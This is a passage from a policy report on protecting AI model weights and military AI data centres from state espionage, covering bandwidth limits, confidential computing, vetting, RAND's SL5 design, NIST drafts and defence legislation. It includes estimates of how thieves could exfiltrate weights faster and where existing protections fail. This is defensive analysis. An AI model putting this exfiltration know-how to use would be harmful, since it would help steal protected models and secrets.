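A thief can shorten these times too. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, and reducing this to 4 would cut the theft from 25 years to just over six, though the stolen model would work somewhat worse. If ten sites hold the same model, each with its own limit of 10 kilobits, a thief with access to all of them could take a tenth of the weights from each in about two and a half years. A thief could also carry the weights out on a one-terabyte disk, which fits in a pocket. The limit on outgoing data is therefore of little use unless guards also search people and control every storage device.

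The limit also does not protect small secrets. A page describing a training method is about 3,000 bytes and could be sent out in 2.4 seconds even at 10 kilobits a second. At a military site, the questions officers ask may be the most valuable data, and a limit low enough to protect them would prevent the site from answering anyone.

### Encrypted computing on the chips

Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them, by processing them in a part of the chip that the rest of the machine cannot read. The chip contains a secret key from the factory, which it uses at startup to sign a measurement of its own software. The owner of the weights checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and running approved software. The chip then decrypts the weights inside the protected area and encrypts its results before they leave.

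Confidential computing mainly stops a dishonest administrator, a hacked operating system or a curious cloud company from reading a customer's data. According to the security company Irregular, it means the model's owner and the user do not have to trust each other with their secrets. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the best next step for protecting model weights, although it was not ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

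It still has important gaps. Thiergart and colleagues write that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to help isolate their memory and check their code, so an attacker who breaks the main processor's protection may get further. Chip manufacturers also do not claim to stop physical attacks on the hardware. And no current product prevents an intruder from combining several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Thiergart and colleagues consider two solutions promising, one of which is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips.

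### Checks on parts and firmware

Digital signatures help protect against tampered firmware. A small, unchangeable component called a root of trust checks the first piece of software before it runs, and that software checks the next. Firmware without a valid signature should not start. This method fails if an attacker steals the manufacturer's signing key or alters the root of trust.

To catch altered hardware, the SL5 draft calls for background checks on developers, lists of approved suppliers, and X-ray and electrical inspection of critical parts. Operators would also test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, to see whether the security features work. This is a good way to find a fault shared by every chip, but it would probably miss a single altered one. If a spy tampers with one chip in a batch of 1,000 and the operator tests 50, the chance of picking the altered chip is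 5 per cent, and even then the test may not reveal the change. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a back door added during manufacturing could bypass every other protection.

Data and models also need checking because both can contain hidden attacks. Under the draft, incoming data would wait in a separate area until software had screened it, and people would review anything suspicious. According to the draft, nobody can yet do these checks reliably against a skilled attacker.

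### Shielding, vetting and two-person rules

Metal shielding in the walls blocks the faint radio signals that equipment gives off, and special power equipment keeps outsiders from detecting variations in electricity use. The SL5 draft adapts the American rules for rooms that hold the most restricted intelligence. It bans all wireless devices, and windows except where safety codes require them. It also requires shielded cabinets for the machines that process the weights, and alarmed conduits for cables that leave the secure area, even when their data is encrypted. RAND goes further at SL5 and asks that answers always take the same time to compute, so that outsiders can't learn anything from delays.

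Because walls don't stop employees who have permission to be inside, the draft has five tiers of vetting, from basic checks up to interviews with employees and their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure area without an escort, and at least two of them must always be there. Moving or changing the weights requires a second person's approval.

A two-person rule stops someone who is acting alone, or a spy who has recruited only one employee. But it fails if the second person doesn't understand what the first is doing, which was a weakness of Microsoft's "digital escorts". The rule might not have stopped Linwei Ding either, because he took design documents, which a rule that applies only to weights does not cover.

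RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some thought a company could not protect the weights without limiting access to people numbering in the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unrealistic. The number matters less if employees can use the model through software that prevents copying. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can ever vet people well enough to protect against a leading state, because they lack the government's legal powers and secret information.

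### RAND's design for sites that run models

In August 2026 RAND published a strategy for "secure inference data centres", purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models. They are meant to protect the weights, the methods built into the software, and the data that users send and receive, and to prevent tampering with any of them.

The design divides the site into strictly separate parts. Data diodes control which way information moves between them, and fixed protocols define which messages may cross. In such a system, the part that receives an officer's question would be unable to read the stored weights. It would pass the question inwards as plain text in a set format, and the answer would return by a separate route. An intruder who took over the receiving part could send more questions but not copy the model.

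RAND wants engineers to verify these protocols formally, which means proving mathematically that they follow their specification in every possible case. Ordinary testing covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Engineers can formally verify a small protocol or circuit but hardly an operating system with tens of millions of lines of code, so the design leaves out every feature the site doesn't need. RAND calls its method "concept-to-circuit" because it takes each security goal from the general plan down to the electronics. A proof covers only what the specification describes, so it wouldn't rule out unexpected behaviour from a hidden extra circuit in a chip.

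This security would make the sites inconvenient to use, because they would have limited connections, fixed software and very restricted physical access. A model could not freely browse the web or use new programs, which rules out many of the jobs people now give to AI agents. The restrictions would have little effect on a small team analysing satellite photographs but would greatly hinder a programmer who needs new tools every week. RAND therefore recommends the sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects but not for general use.

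RAND thinks such a site could be built today with proven technology. In 2024 it concluded that SL5 was impossible, but the new design avoids much of the difficulty by excluding training, software changes and most connections. RAND also recommends that governments and companies start on detailed designs and prototypes, so the technology may have been proven only in separate parts, not yet as a complete data centre.

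Even planning a secure AI data centre has been difficult. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) described using STPA, a method from safety engineering, to plan one that could withstand attacks by a state. Engineers using STPA list the losses they want to prevent and work out which actions, or failures to act, could cause them. Comer and Young found that discussing users' needs helped to settle disputes about security, but that only specialists in each subject could make the plan both general and accurate.

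### Why training sites are harder to seal

Training is harder to protect than inference, partly because researchers who train models constantly try new code, while an inference site can run the same approved program for months. The SL5 draft bans interactive programming inside weight enclaves, so even a small correction to code that uses the weights must be tested and signed first.

Training also needs enormous amounts of outside data, and every delivery could contain poisoned examples. More people need access too. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails every day, and sometimes every hour, at the scale of modern AI data centres. Each repair may bring technicians and new parts close to the weights. Large inference sites have the same problem, but they can usually move users to other machines, while one failure can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. Developers save copies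 of the weights so they can recover from failures, and those copies could also be stolen.

Training across several sites is the hardest case. Each site works out adjustments to the weights, and the sites must regularly combine them. If one exchange is a terabyte, it takes 93 days at 1 megabit a second, and an ordinary training run may need many thousands of exchanges. A data-rate limit low enough to protect the weights would therefore make this kind of training impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could instead carry encrypted disks between sites once a day while the model learns by trial and error. This would require a different way of training, and they are not sure it would work.

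Armed forces can avoid some of these problems by running models that companies have already trained, but the developers' copies remain at less protected commercial sites. If the Pentagon trains models further on secret documents, it will need a secure training site of its own.

### NIST's draft and the gaps in existing standards

The government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's first response is the draft guide SP 800-239 by Guo and Tomlinson. It makes six broad recommendations:

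- Guard the gateway through which users reach the model, record questions and answers, and look for attempts at distillation.
- Monitor the whole site, including who uses the data and each version of a model.
- Check every user, device and program continually (an approach called zero trust), and use roots of trust and confidential computing.
- Require a person's approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
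- Design the work so that it can continue safely when hardware fails.
- Build in security and ways of verifying it from the start.

These six recommendations are sensible, but an operator could follow them all and still have little idea whether the site would stop a foreign intelligence service. For example, Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security sites can limit the rate of incoming and outgoing data, but they do not recommend a particular limit. They describe the guide as groundwork for later guidelines. The guide was still an initial draft when the comment period closed in September. NIST is also preparing AI additions to its SP 800-53 catalogue, in a project it has renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems.

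The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains why operators cannot simply apply the older standards. The foundation, a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that the standards work well for the systems they were written for, but that nobody had written them for AI training. It identified six main gaps:

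| Area | Problem for AI training |
|---|---|
| Internal traffic | Older defences concentrate on data entering and leaving, but most training traffic moves between chips inside |
| Management systems | An intruder in the systems that control the servers could affect the whole cluster |
| Hardware and firmware | There are many components to trust, and few suppliers, so buyers have little power to demand changes |
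| Saved copies of the model | Existing rules do not protect them well enough |
| Detection and response | The traffic may be too fast to inspect, and stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time |
| Buildings and emissions | Outside classified sites, standards rarely call for enough protection against electromagnetic leaks |

Until a dedicated standard exists, the foundation recommends starting with the strictest set of controls in NIST's catalogue and adding the controls AI needs. It advises operators to treat stored copies of a model and the management network as their most sensitive systems, and to prepare for weight theft and tampering with training, which may take a long time to recover from. The SL5 Task Force takes a similar approach and also builds on NIST's catalogue, but it aims to stop a much stronger attacker.

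Under a 2014 law, NIST's standards do not apply to national security systems unless the responsible officials agree. These systems include classified ones and many that directly support military operations. They have their own rules, which draw heavily on NIST's catalogue. The Pentagon's high-performance computing programme helped to organise the July workshop, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), so some of the people who would have to approve a military version are already involved. For commercial sites, the law firm Wiley Rein noted in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the government could later write the guide into its contracts.

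### Costs in money, speed and staff

There are few reliable public figures for the total cost of SL5. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, but that estimate predates both RAND's inference design and the SL5 draft.

Lost computing time may be one of the larger costs. Suppose a site has 67,000 chips, as in the earlier illustration of a 100-megawatt data centre, and an hour of each chip's time is worth $2. Stopping the site for one day to investigate a possible intruder would cost about $3.2 million. A good spy leaves little evidence, and a commercial operator will be tempted to keep the site running unless the evidence is strong.

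Security also slows people down. Programmers wait for approval, engineers cannot connect their usual tools, and visitors need escorts. At SL5, RAND would have the operator tolerate a serious breakdown rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the fault. Commanders may find that hard to accept in a war, when they need the model most. A military site that follows this rule therefore needs spare equipment inside, and probably a second site.

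Staffing needs also grow quickly. Keeping two people in one secure area around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. All nine would need the highest level of vetting, and many would need rare technical skills.

### Whether existing sites can be upgraded

Thiergart and colleagues argue that operators cannot add the slowest security measures in time if they wait until the need is urgent. IAPS agrees that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that for some features it is the only option. For example, a chip manufacturer needs years to design new security features, and a data centre owner can't add them to chips it has already bought.

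The case for upgrading existing data centres is stronger for other measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how countries could enforce limits on AI. Its paper *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes protections that operators could add to existing data centres to guard against hidden leaks. The aim is to check that a country isn't secretly breaking an agreement. Inspectors would place devices on the network to intercept traffic, and these would have to catch all or nearly all communication to be effective. A defender against spies could use some of the same methods, but they would not repair a chip that someone altered in the factory.

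An existing site can improve its security considerably without reaching SL5. Within months or a few years, its operator can vet staff, require signed software, remove unnecessary connections and limit outgoing data. Adding shielding to a finished hall is much harder, especially if the hall has to stay in operation, and new chips may require replacing most of the building's equipment.

The Pentagon's planned AI Arsenal sites have an advantage here, because the government can specify the walls, power supply and networks before construction begins. At Fort Bliss, the Army would use part of a commercial site due to open at the end of 2027, before the SL5 Task Force's target date. If the Army wants to run its most secret models there, it will need to agree with Carlyle on separate networks and shielding during construction, or be ready to rebuild its portion later.

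## How assessments are used to justify security measures

Whether the Army gets separate networks and shielding at Fort Bliss depends on what laws, directives and contracts require. People who propose such requirements usually justify them with an assessment of China. A finding typically becomes a requirement in four steps: somebody publishes it, witnesses present it to Congress, the president or Congress issues an order, and the Pentagon writes the order into its contracts. Many findings do not get through all four steps, and some orders come before the assessment that is supposed to support them.

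### How one finding travelled

The accusation that Chinese companies distil American models went through the first three steps in about four months. Anthropic published its count of fraudulent accounts in February 2026. On 16 April Mahmood described China to a House committee as a "fast-following adversary" whose shortages of capital, talent and chips push it towards illegitimate methods. A week later Kratsios released the White House memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns. On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), instructing defence and intelligence agencies to help American AI companies protect their technology, "including from malicious distillation attacks".

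The charge has not reached the fourth step, because the memorandum involves only "willing" companies and doesn't oblige any developer to act against distillation.

The accusation also changed as it spread. Kratsios accused Chinese companies of distillation, which is done through customer accounts and requires no break-in. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. These two problems need different defences. A developer can fight distillation by checking who its customers are and watching for unusual patterns of questions, but shielded rooms and guards would not stop it.

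### The Action Plan's high-security data centres

The U.S. government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". It recommended that government agencies use classified computing more widely. It also recommended new technical standards, which led to NIST's draft guide. The plan only makes recommendations, so it does not bind the Pentagon or its contractors.

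The passage on these data centres contains no reference to an assessment of China. Its argument is that AI is good at processing raw intelligence, so agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. This is a sound reason for strong protection, and would be even if Chinese AI were years behind, but it doesn't establish how much protection is enough. The passage's wording is close to RAND's definition of SL5, a security level that nobody could reach at the time.

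Another recommendation in the plan could work against this one. It calls for the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computers in a national emergency. In a major war, some military AI might therefore run in ordinary commercial data centres when foreign spies and saboteurs had the most reason to attack them.

### The defence act for 2026

Every year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy and authorises spending. Because it nearly always passes, legislators also use it to enact other measures. In the act for fiscal year 2019, they effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, extends this approach to AI.

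The requirements in the table follow the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which mentions no assessment behind them. The last two columns therefore pair each requirement with the closest published evidence.

| Section | Requirement | Closest evidence | Does it support the measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
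| 1512 | A Pentagon-wide security policy for AI, covering counterfeit parts, poisoned data, unauthorised access and tricks that defeat safeguards | RAND's 2024 list of 38 ways to steal weights | Yes for theft, less for the other dangers |
| 1513 | Physical and cyber security requirements for the AI the Pentagon buys | The same study | Yes, but not for any particular level of strictness |
| 1532 | A ban on Pentagon use of AI from DeepSeek, its parent company High Flyer, and China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | CAISI's 2025 tests of DeepSeek | Partly, since the tests covered only one company |
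| 6601 | NSA guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states | RAND's 2024 study | Yes |
| 6604 | Removal of DeepSeek from intelligence agencies' systems | CAISI's 2025 tests | Mostly |

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to work with industry and academics on a framework of good security practice, covering dangers such as insiders and tampering. The Pentagon must then change its purchasing regulations, or do something similar, so that the framework applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that the framework must build on existing standards, including NIST's guides and the Pentagon's cyber security certification for contractors. The requirements would eventually appear in data centre operators' contracts, and an operator that ignored them could lose its contract.

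This could take years. The Pentagon announced its certification scheme in 2019 but only began writing it into contracts in November 2025. For section 1513, Congress asked only for a progress report by 16 June 2026.

The ban on Chinese models is easier to enforce, but the strength of the evidence for it depends on how someone uses the model. Anyone who types a question into DeepSeek's app sends it to a company that has to obey Chinese intelligence law, and in April 2025 the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of passing American users' data to China. A downloaded copy on an isolated network can't send data out. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's model was much easier to hijack is a good reason not to use a downloaded copy in agents that read outside documents, but it isn't evidence of a back door. The Pentagon lost little through the ban, because American models did better in CAISI's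 tests. The defence secretary can grant waivers for research, evaluation and counterintelligence, so American officials can still study the models the PLA uses.

In two other sections, Congress ordered assessments that should have come earlier. Section 1535 requires a steering committee of senior Pentagon officials to report by 31 January 2027 on where adversaries' AI is heading and how to counter it. The deadline for creating the committee was 1 April 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it existed. It has no staff or budget of its own and may meet only three or four times before the report is due.

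Section 1533 gives another group of officials until January 2028 to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems, including their security. A system counts as major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A targeting model trained on secret files might therefore be left out if only 50 analysts use it, even though it would be much more valuable to a spy than a chatbot that answers personnel questions.

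### NSPM-11

NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Biden's memorandum had required the intelligence agencies to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and how foreign governments might disrupt them. Trump's is more concerned with getting AI to soldiers and analysts quickly, but contains several orders on security:

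- By 3 September 2026, officials had to produce a plan for giving national security agencies enough computing power. It should include AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", if Congress provides the money.
- By 3 October, the defence and intelligence agencies and the Department of Energy had to develop partnerships with AI companies. These may include sharing intelligence on threats, helping to vet staff, and improving the physical and cyber security of data centres.
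- By the same date, they had to write a joint strategy with minimum security practices for the AI that national security agencies use.

Trump justified the new policy by saying that "competitors" had kept building military AI while bureaucracy under earlier administrations held up American adoption. The White House did not name China or cite an assessment in the memorandum. Its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), gave a different reason, "surging demand" for AI within the government. Published assessments support the partnerships well, because RAND and several agencies had already described the threat to AI companies. They offer less support for the claim that American forces were adopting AI too slowly, because little public evidence shows how widely the PLA uses it. The memorandum also orders some of the evidence for its own measures, since Trump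 told the Director of National Intelligence to make foreign AI a priority for collection and analysis.

Some of the orders would give spies more targets. Trump wants agencies to make the newest commercial models available "without delay", which means more copies of valuable weights at more sites. Agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing data and models across "multiple enclaves", the separate networks that keep different groups of secrets apart. A model trained on one enclave's secrets could carry them into another through such an exchange, unless somebody checks what it learned.

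The memorandum affects contracts unusually directly. Agencies must make sure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces rely on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, though agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. A clause against secret changes could help prevent sabotage through a tampered software update, but it doesn't protect against theft, because a thief can copy a model without changing it.

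### The bill for 2027

The House passed its version of the next defence act on 22 July 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers published versions that day and still disagreed on some points. The bill had not yet become law.

The committees' June drafts are the clearest guide to what legislators wanted. The U.S. Senate committee's draft is *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), and the House committee's is on the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor. The table uses the section numbers and subjects in those drafts, which negotiators may since have changed or dropped.

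| Draft and section | Subject | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate 1634 | Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors | Strong: Linwei Ding took files from Google for months |
| Senate 1655 | Prototypes of secure AI data centres | Good: RAND thinks a secure site for running models is possible with proven technology |
| Senate 1651, House 1522 | Bans on the AI of certain companies | Mixed, as with the 2026 ban |
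| House 2825 | Restrictions on data facility equipment on land leased from the Pentagon | Chinese parts are common, but no public case shows a tampered one in an AI data centre |
| House 875 | Limits on buying solar panels and inverters from "foreign entities of concern" | Reuters's 2025 report of unexplained radios in Chinese inverters |
| Senate 846, House 1814 | A ban on Pentagon use of Chinese-made optical fibre | Weak |
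| Senate 1248 | A yearly assessment of how certain AI chips add to China's military power | None needed, since it orders an assessment |

House section 2825 is the most relevant to Fort Bliss. Its title suggests that legislators took up the equipment problem, as Garamendi had proposed, but does not mention the builders and operators he also wanted the Pentagon to vet.

The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants the Pentagon to write a strategy for building more private data centres on bases and to continue its annual report on China's military until January 2032. Legislators could cite each year's report as evidence for such measures.

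The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) contains one new provision. Section 234 would create a trial of software that tracks where an AI system's sensitive data is and who can reach it. Such software might have helped in a case like Ding's if somebody had acted on its warnings. A trial is a modest step, but unlike a ban, it would produce evidence about whether the measure works.

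### Chinese parts and staff

The Action Plan recommends building American AI computing on American products and keeping adversaries' communications and information technology out of the power and telecoms systems that support it. This exclusion is broad enough to cover a Chinese network switch or the electronic controls on a transformer, but it probably wouldn't cover a transformer without such controls.

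The two arguments for excluding Chinese parts are that they might contain hidden devices and that China might stop selling them in a crisis. Each argument needs different evidence. The proposed ban on optical fibre makes more sense under the second, because buying fibre elsewhere would make the Pentagon less dependent on Chinese suppliers. Fibre is a strand of glass with no electronics in which to hide a transmitter. The transceivers at each end do contain electronics, and many of them also come from China, so a ban that covers fibre but not transceivers would still allow the parts in which a device is easier to hide.

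Replacing parts can also take so long that a ban has little effect at first. A sudden ban on Chinese transformers would delay new data centres, including secure ones. A rule that started with network equipment and management controllers would deal with the most dangerous parts first.

The limit on staff became a rule much faster. The Pentagon banned its cloud suppliers from using staff in China two months after ProPublica reported on Microsoft's engineers there. The ban would have been sensible even if no Chinese agency had thought of using the engineers, so officials did not need an intelligence assessment or proof of theft.

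A rule based on nationality is harder to justify for staff in the United States, because it would deprive AI companies of many good engineers and spies could still recruit the remaining staff. The Senate's proposal for insider threat reporting fits the evidence better because it does not depend on where a person was born.

### Data centres abroad and chip exports

American companies also run AI abroad, where the government has less control over buildings and staff. The Action Plan proposes to help companies export complete packages of American chips, models and software if the deals meet security requirements that the United States approves. It leaves those requirements to later negotiation.

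In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a stricter rule, which would have made companies meet security standards before they installed large numbers of American AI chips in most countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, shortly before companies had to comply. Both administrations believed that China wanted the technology, but Biden's officials worried more about losing control of it, while Trump's worried more about losing customers to Chinese suppliers.

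Shah and Feldman warned about Chinese tenants in shared buildings abroad but gave no example involving an AI company. Iranian drones, however, have hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf. Among the dangers to foreign sites, public evidence is therefore strongest for drone attacks, which login rules and encryption cannot prevent.

Export controls on chips, by contrast, are meant to slow China's own AI, and the chip shortage the Pentagon described suggests they have had some effect. But they may also make spying more attractive, because a country short of chips gains more from stealing methods that need less computing power. Strict export controls are therefore a reason to spend more on security as well. If Congress keeps Senate section 1248, the Pentagon would have to estimate each year how much certain AI chips help China's military, which would give both supporters and opponents of exports better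 evidence than they have now.

### The hearings of 2026

At hearings, witnesses can base recommendations on assessments. In April 2026 two House committee chairmen opened a joint investigation into the risks of Chinese AI models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *AI Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). The committees published their findings in November, but the June draft of the House defence bill had already included a ban on certain companies' AI.

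In the same year, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the House Select Committee on China that Beijing's campaign to obtain American secrets had been "instrumental" in its economic and military rise (IANS, *US warns China stealing AI secrets*). He was describing decades of spying on all kinds of technology, so his judgement is much better evidence of China's general intentions than of losses from AI data centres.

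H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July that American counterintelligence had "lagged way behind" the threat. He said this was because counterterrorism took resources away from tracking Chinese spies in American companies after the attacks of 11 September 2001. At the same hearing, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at the companies that build frontier models. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that private companies had become important targets and criticised the Trump administration for easing restrictions on chip exports to China.

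The witnesses had served presidents of both parties, which makes their agreement more persuasive. But they no longer worked for those governments, and Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports no new cases or figures from them. Their testimony supports spending more on counterintelligence in general, but is little help in choosing between, say, more FBI agents and better-shielded data centres. Defense One also noted that recent orders on quantum computing give the FBI and intelligence agencies specific duties to protect research from spies, while the White House has not set up an equivalent framework for AI.

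Companies have complained since long before AI that they report intrusions to the government but learn little in return, often because the useful details are classified. A 2015 law set up a voluntary system for exchanging information on cyber threats. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the law had expired on 30 January 2026 and that the 2026 defence act had not renewed it. The House committee's draft of the 2027 act would renew it.

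NSPM-11 and the CIA's briefings should help the largest AI developers. But the reported recipients of the briefings do not include the firms that will build on Army land or the companies that make cooling systems and management controllers. Those companies may need warnings more than Google does, because they have fewer security specialists.

### What an upgrade has to achieve

An assessment can establish that a threat exists without showing that a particular measure is worth its price. The following example is purely illustrative. A government is considering a $500 million security upgrade for a data centre. A successful theft would cost the country $20 billion in lost military advantage, exposed secrets and replacement work. The upgrade pays for itself if it reduces the chance of that loss, over the life of the site, by more than

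$500 million ÷ $20 billion = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

Lowering the chance from 10 per cent to 7 would be worth the money, but lowering it only to 8 would not. The starting level doesn't matter, so a fall from 60 per cent to 57 would be just as good.

The 2.5 points refer to the chance of a loss, but security measures mostly change the chance that an attack succeeds. How far the upgrade must reduce that chance therefore depends on how likely an attack is. The reduction must be 2.5 points if an attack is certain, and 25 points if the chance of an attack is only one in ten.

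| Chance of a serious attack | Necessary fall in its chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 25 points |
| 25% | more than 10 points |
| 50% | more than 5 points |
| 80% | more than about 3 points |

The upgrade must also reduce the chance of loss by more if thieves could copy the same model elsewhere. If half of the $20 billion loss would happen anyway because they could copy the model from its developer, the upgrade protects only $10 billion and must reduce the chance of loss by 5 percentage points to justify its cost.

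Delay can matter as much as the upgrade's price. In the earlier example of a 100-megawatt site, a day of computing was worth about $3.2 million. If the upgrade delays the opening by six months, the government loses about $590 million of computing, which is more than the upgrade costs. To justify the combined cost, the upgrade would have to cut the chance of a $20 billion loss by about 5.4 percentage points.

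Public assessments supply very few of these numbers.

There is no reliable public figure for the cost of bringing a large site up to SL5. The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for the AI Arsenal covers buildings and computers as well as security.

RAND's figures for training costs give a minimum estimate of the loss if a model is stolen, which is nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. If that were the whole loss, a $500 million security upgrade would cost more than it saved, even if it prevented a theft that was otherwise certain. The case for expensive security therefore depends on the model's military value and the secrets it holds, and no public assessment puts a dollar value on those.

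Agencies say that China is trying to steal AI technology, but they have not published a probability of attack for any kind of military data centre.

**The effect of the upgrade.** RAND's security levels do not give the chance of a break-in before or after an upgrade.

Even a published probability might not be precise enough. "Likely" covers 55 to 80 per cent on the American scale, a range ten times as wide as the 2.5 points on which the decision depends. Analysts use such words because they seldom know the probability more precisely. Officials with secret information may narrow the range, but they still have to judge how much damage a loss would do and how well the upgrade would work.

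Cheap measures need much less evidence. Removing old accounts and requiring a second person to approve changes might cost a site $2 million. These measures would cover that cost if they cut the chance of the same $20 billion loss by a hundredth of a percentage point. Officials can reasonably order them in response to a very general warning, but need a more specific one to justify rebuilding a hall or banning widely used parts.

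### Opposite policies from one finding

The finding that China is close behind in AI appears in arguments for tighter security, because a single theft might then close the gap. Officials also cite it to argue for building faster with fewer checks, on the grounds that the United States could lose its lead if there is any delay.

Both arguments appear in the Action Plan, which calls for data centres that can withstand attacks by the strongest states and for exempting many data centre projects from detailed environmental review. Section 1522 of the House draft for 2027 would ban certain companies' AI, and section 1523 contains a "rapid deployment framework" for AI models.

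The Pentagon's leadership has mostly prioritised speed. In an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (AI that does not quite do what its users intend). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) similarly describes NSPM-11 as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

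The opposite finding can also support security measures. Mahmood, for example, argues that weakness drives China to steal. If a small gap and a large gap both lead to the same recommendation, the size of the gap does not determine that recommendation, but it does affect how much a theft would be worth. A stolen frontier model saves far more time for a country that is two years behind than for one that is four months behind. A narrow gap therefore weakens the case for spending heavily to guard ordinary commercial weights, but it does not weaken the case for guarding secret data, which is just as valuable to China however good its own models are.

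Security measures conflict with speed when they hold up construction or keep new models away from users, but checking customers' identities or limiting access to weights delays a data centre very little. In section 1513, Congress told the Pentagon to weigh the drawbacks of slowing down AI against the benefits of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favour speed, and think Congress may have to press hard to get a serious analysis of dangers such as tampering.

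## How threat assessments go wrong, and how China responds to them

A government that overrates China's AI may waste money, delay its own projects and drive away good scientists, while one that underrates it may leave its own best models poorly guarded. American intelligence agencies made both kinds of error about the Soviet Union between 1946 and 1961, and historians can now compare their secret forecasts with what the Soviets actually had.

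### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. In *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an American intelligence officer recalls newspapers saying that the Soviets had hundreds of working launchers.

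The secret forecasts were little better. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) reprints an internal CIA history that compares the intelligence agencies' February 1960 forecast with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had.

| Middle of | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
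| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

The agencies' joint forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In August 1960 they could not agree on a new forecast for mid-1963, so they printed three, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers. In *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, available in declassified form from the Office of the Historian, they admitted that they had too little direct evidence to establish the scale or pace of the Soviet programme.

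Soviet secrecy and bluffing caused part of the error. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country was mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts believed him. The analysts also saw the Soviets repeatedly testing their first missile, and wrongly took this capability as a sign that they would deploy it widely. But the missile was huge, and crews could not keep it fuelled for long. The Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model, although they could have built many more, according to a September 1961 memorandum published by the Office of the Historian.

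Analysts also gave too little weight to what they had failed to find. In February 1960 Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, reported that nobody had identified any operational launch sites. He estimated that a force of 500 missiles would have needed up to 500,000 construction workers, who would have been hard to hide. Army intelligence complained that the other agencies were dismissing such evidence and overestimating as a result. The Air Force replied that the cameras must have missed the sites. Nobody could disprove this, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

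Satellites settled the question, with help from a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British. According to the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies cut their estimate of current strength in September 1961 to 10 to 25 launchers, while the Air Force still estimated about 50. The agencies' new forecast for mid-1963 was 75 to 125, which proved correct. By then it was clear that the United States had been ahead since at least 1959.

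Some counts of Chinese data centres can lead to a similar mistake. Strider and SCSP's total of 750 exaflops includes unfinished sites at their planned maximum, so it isn't a measure of the computing power China has now.

### The first Soviet bomb

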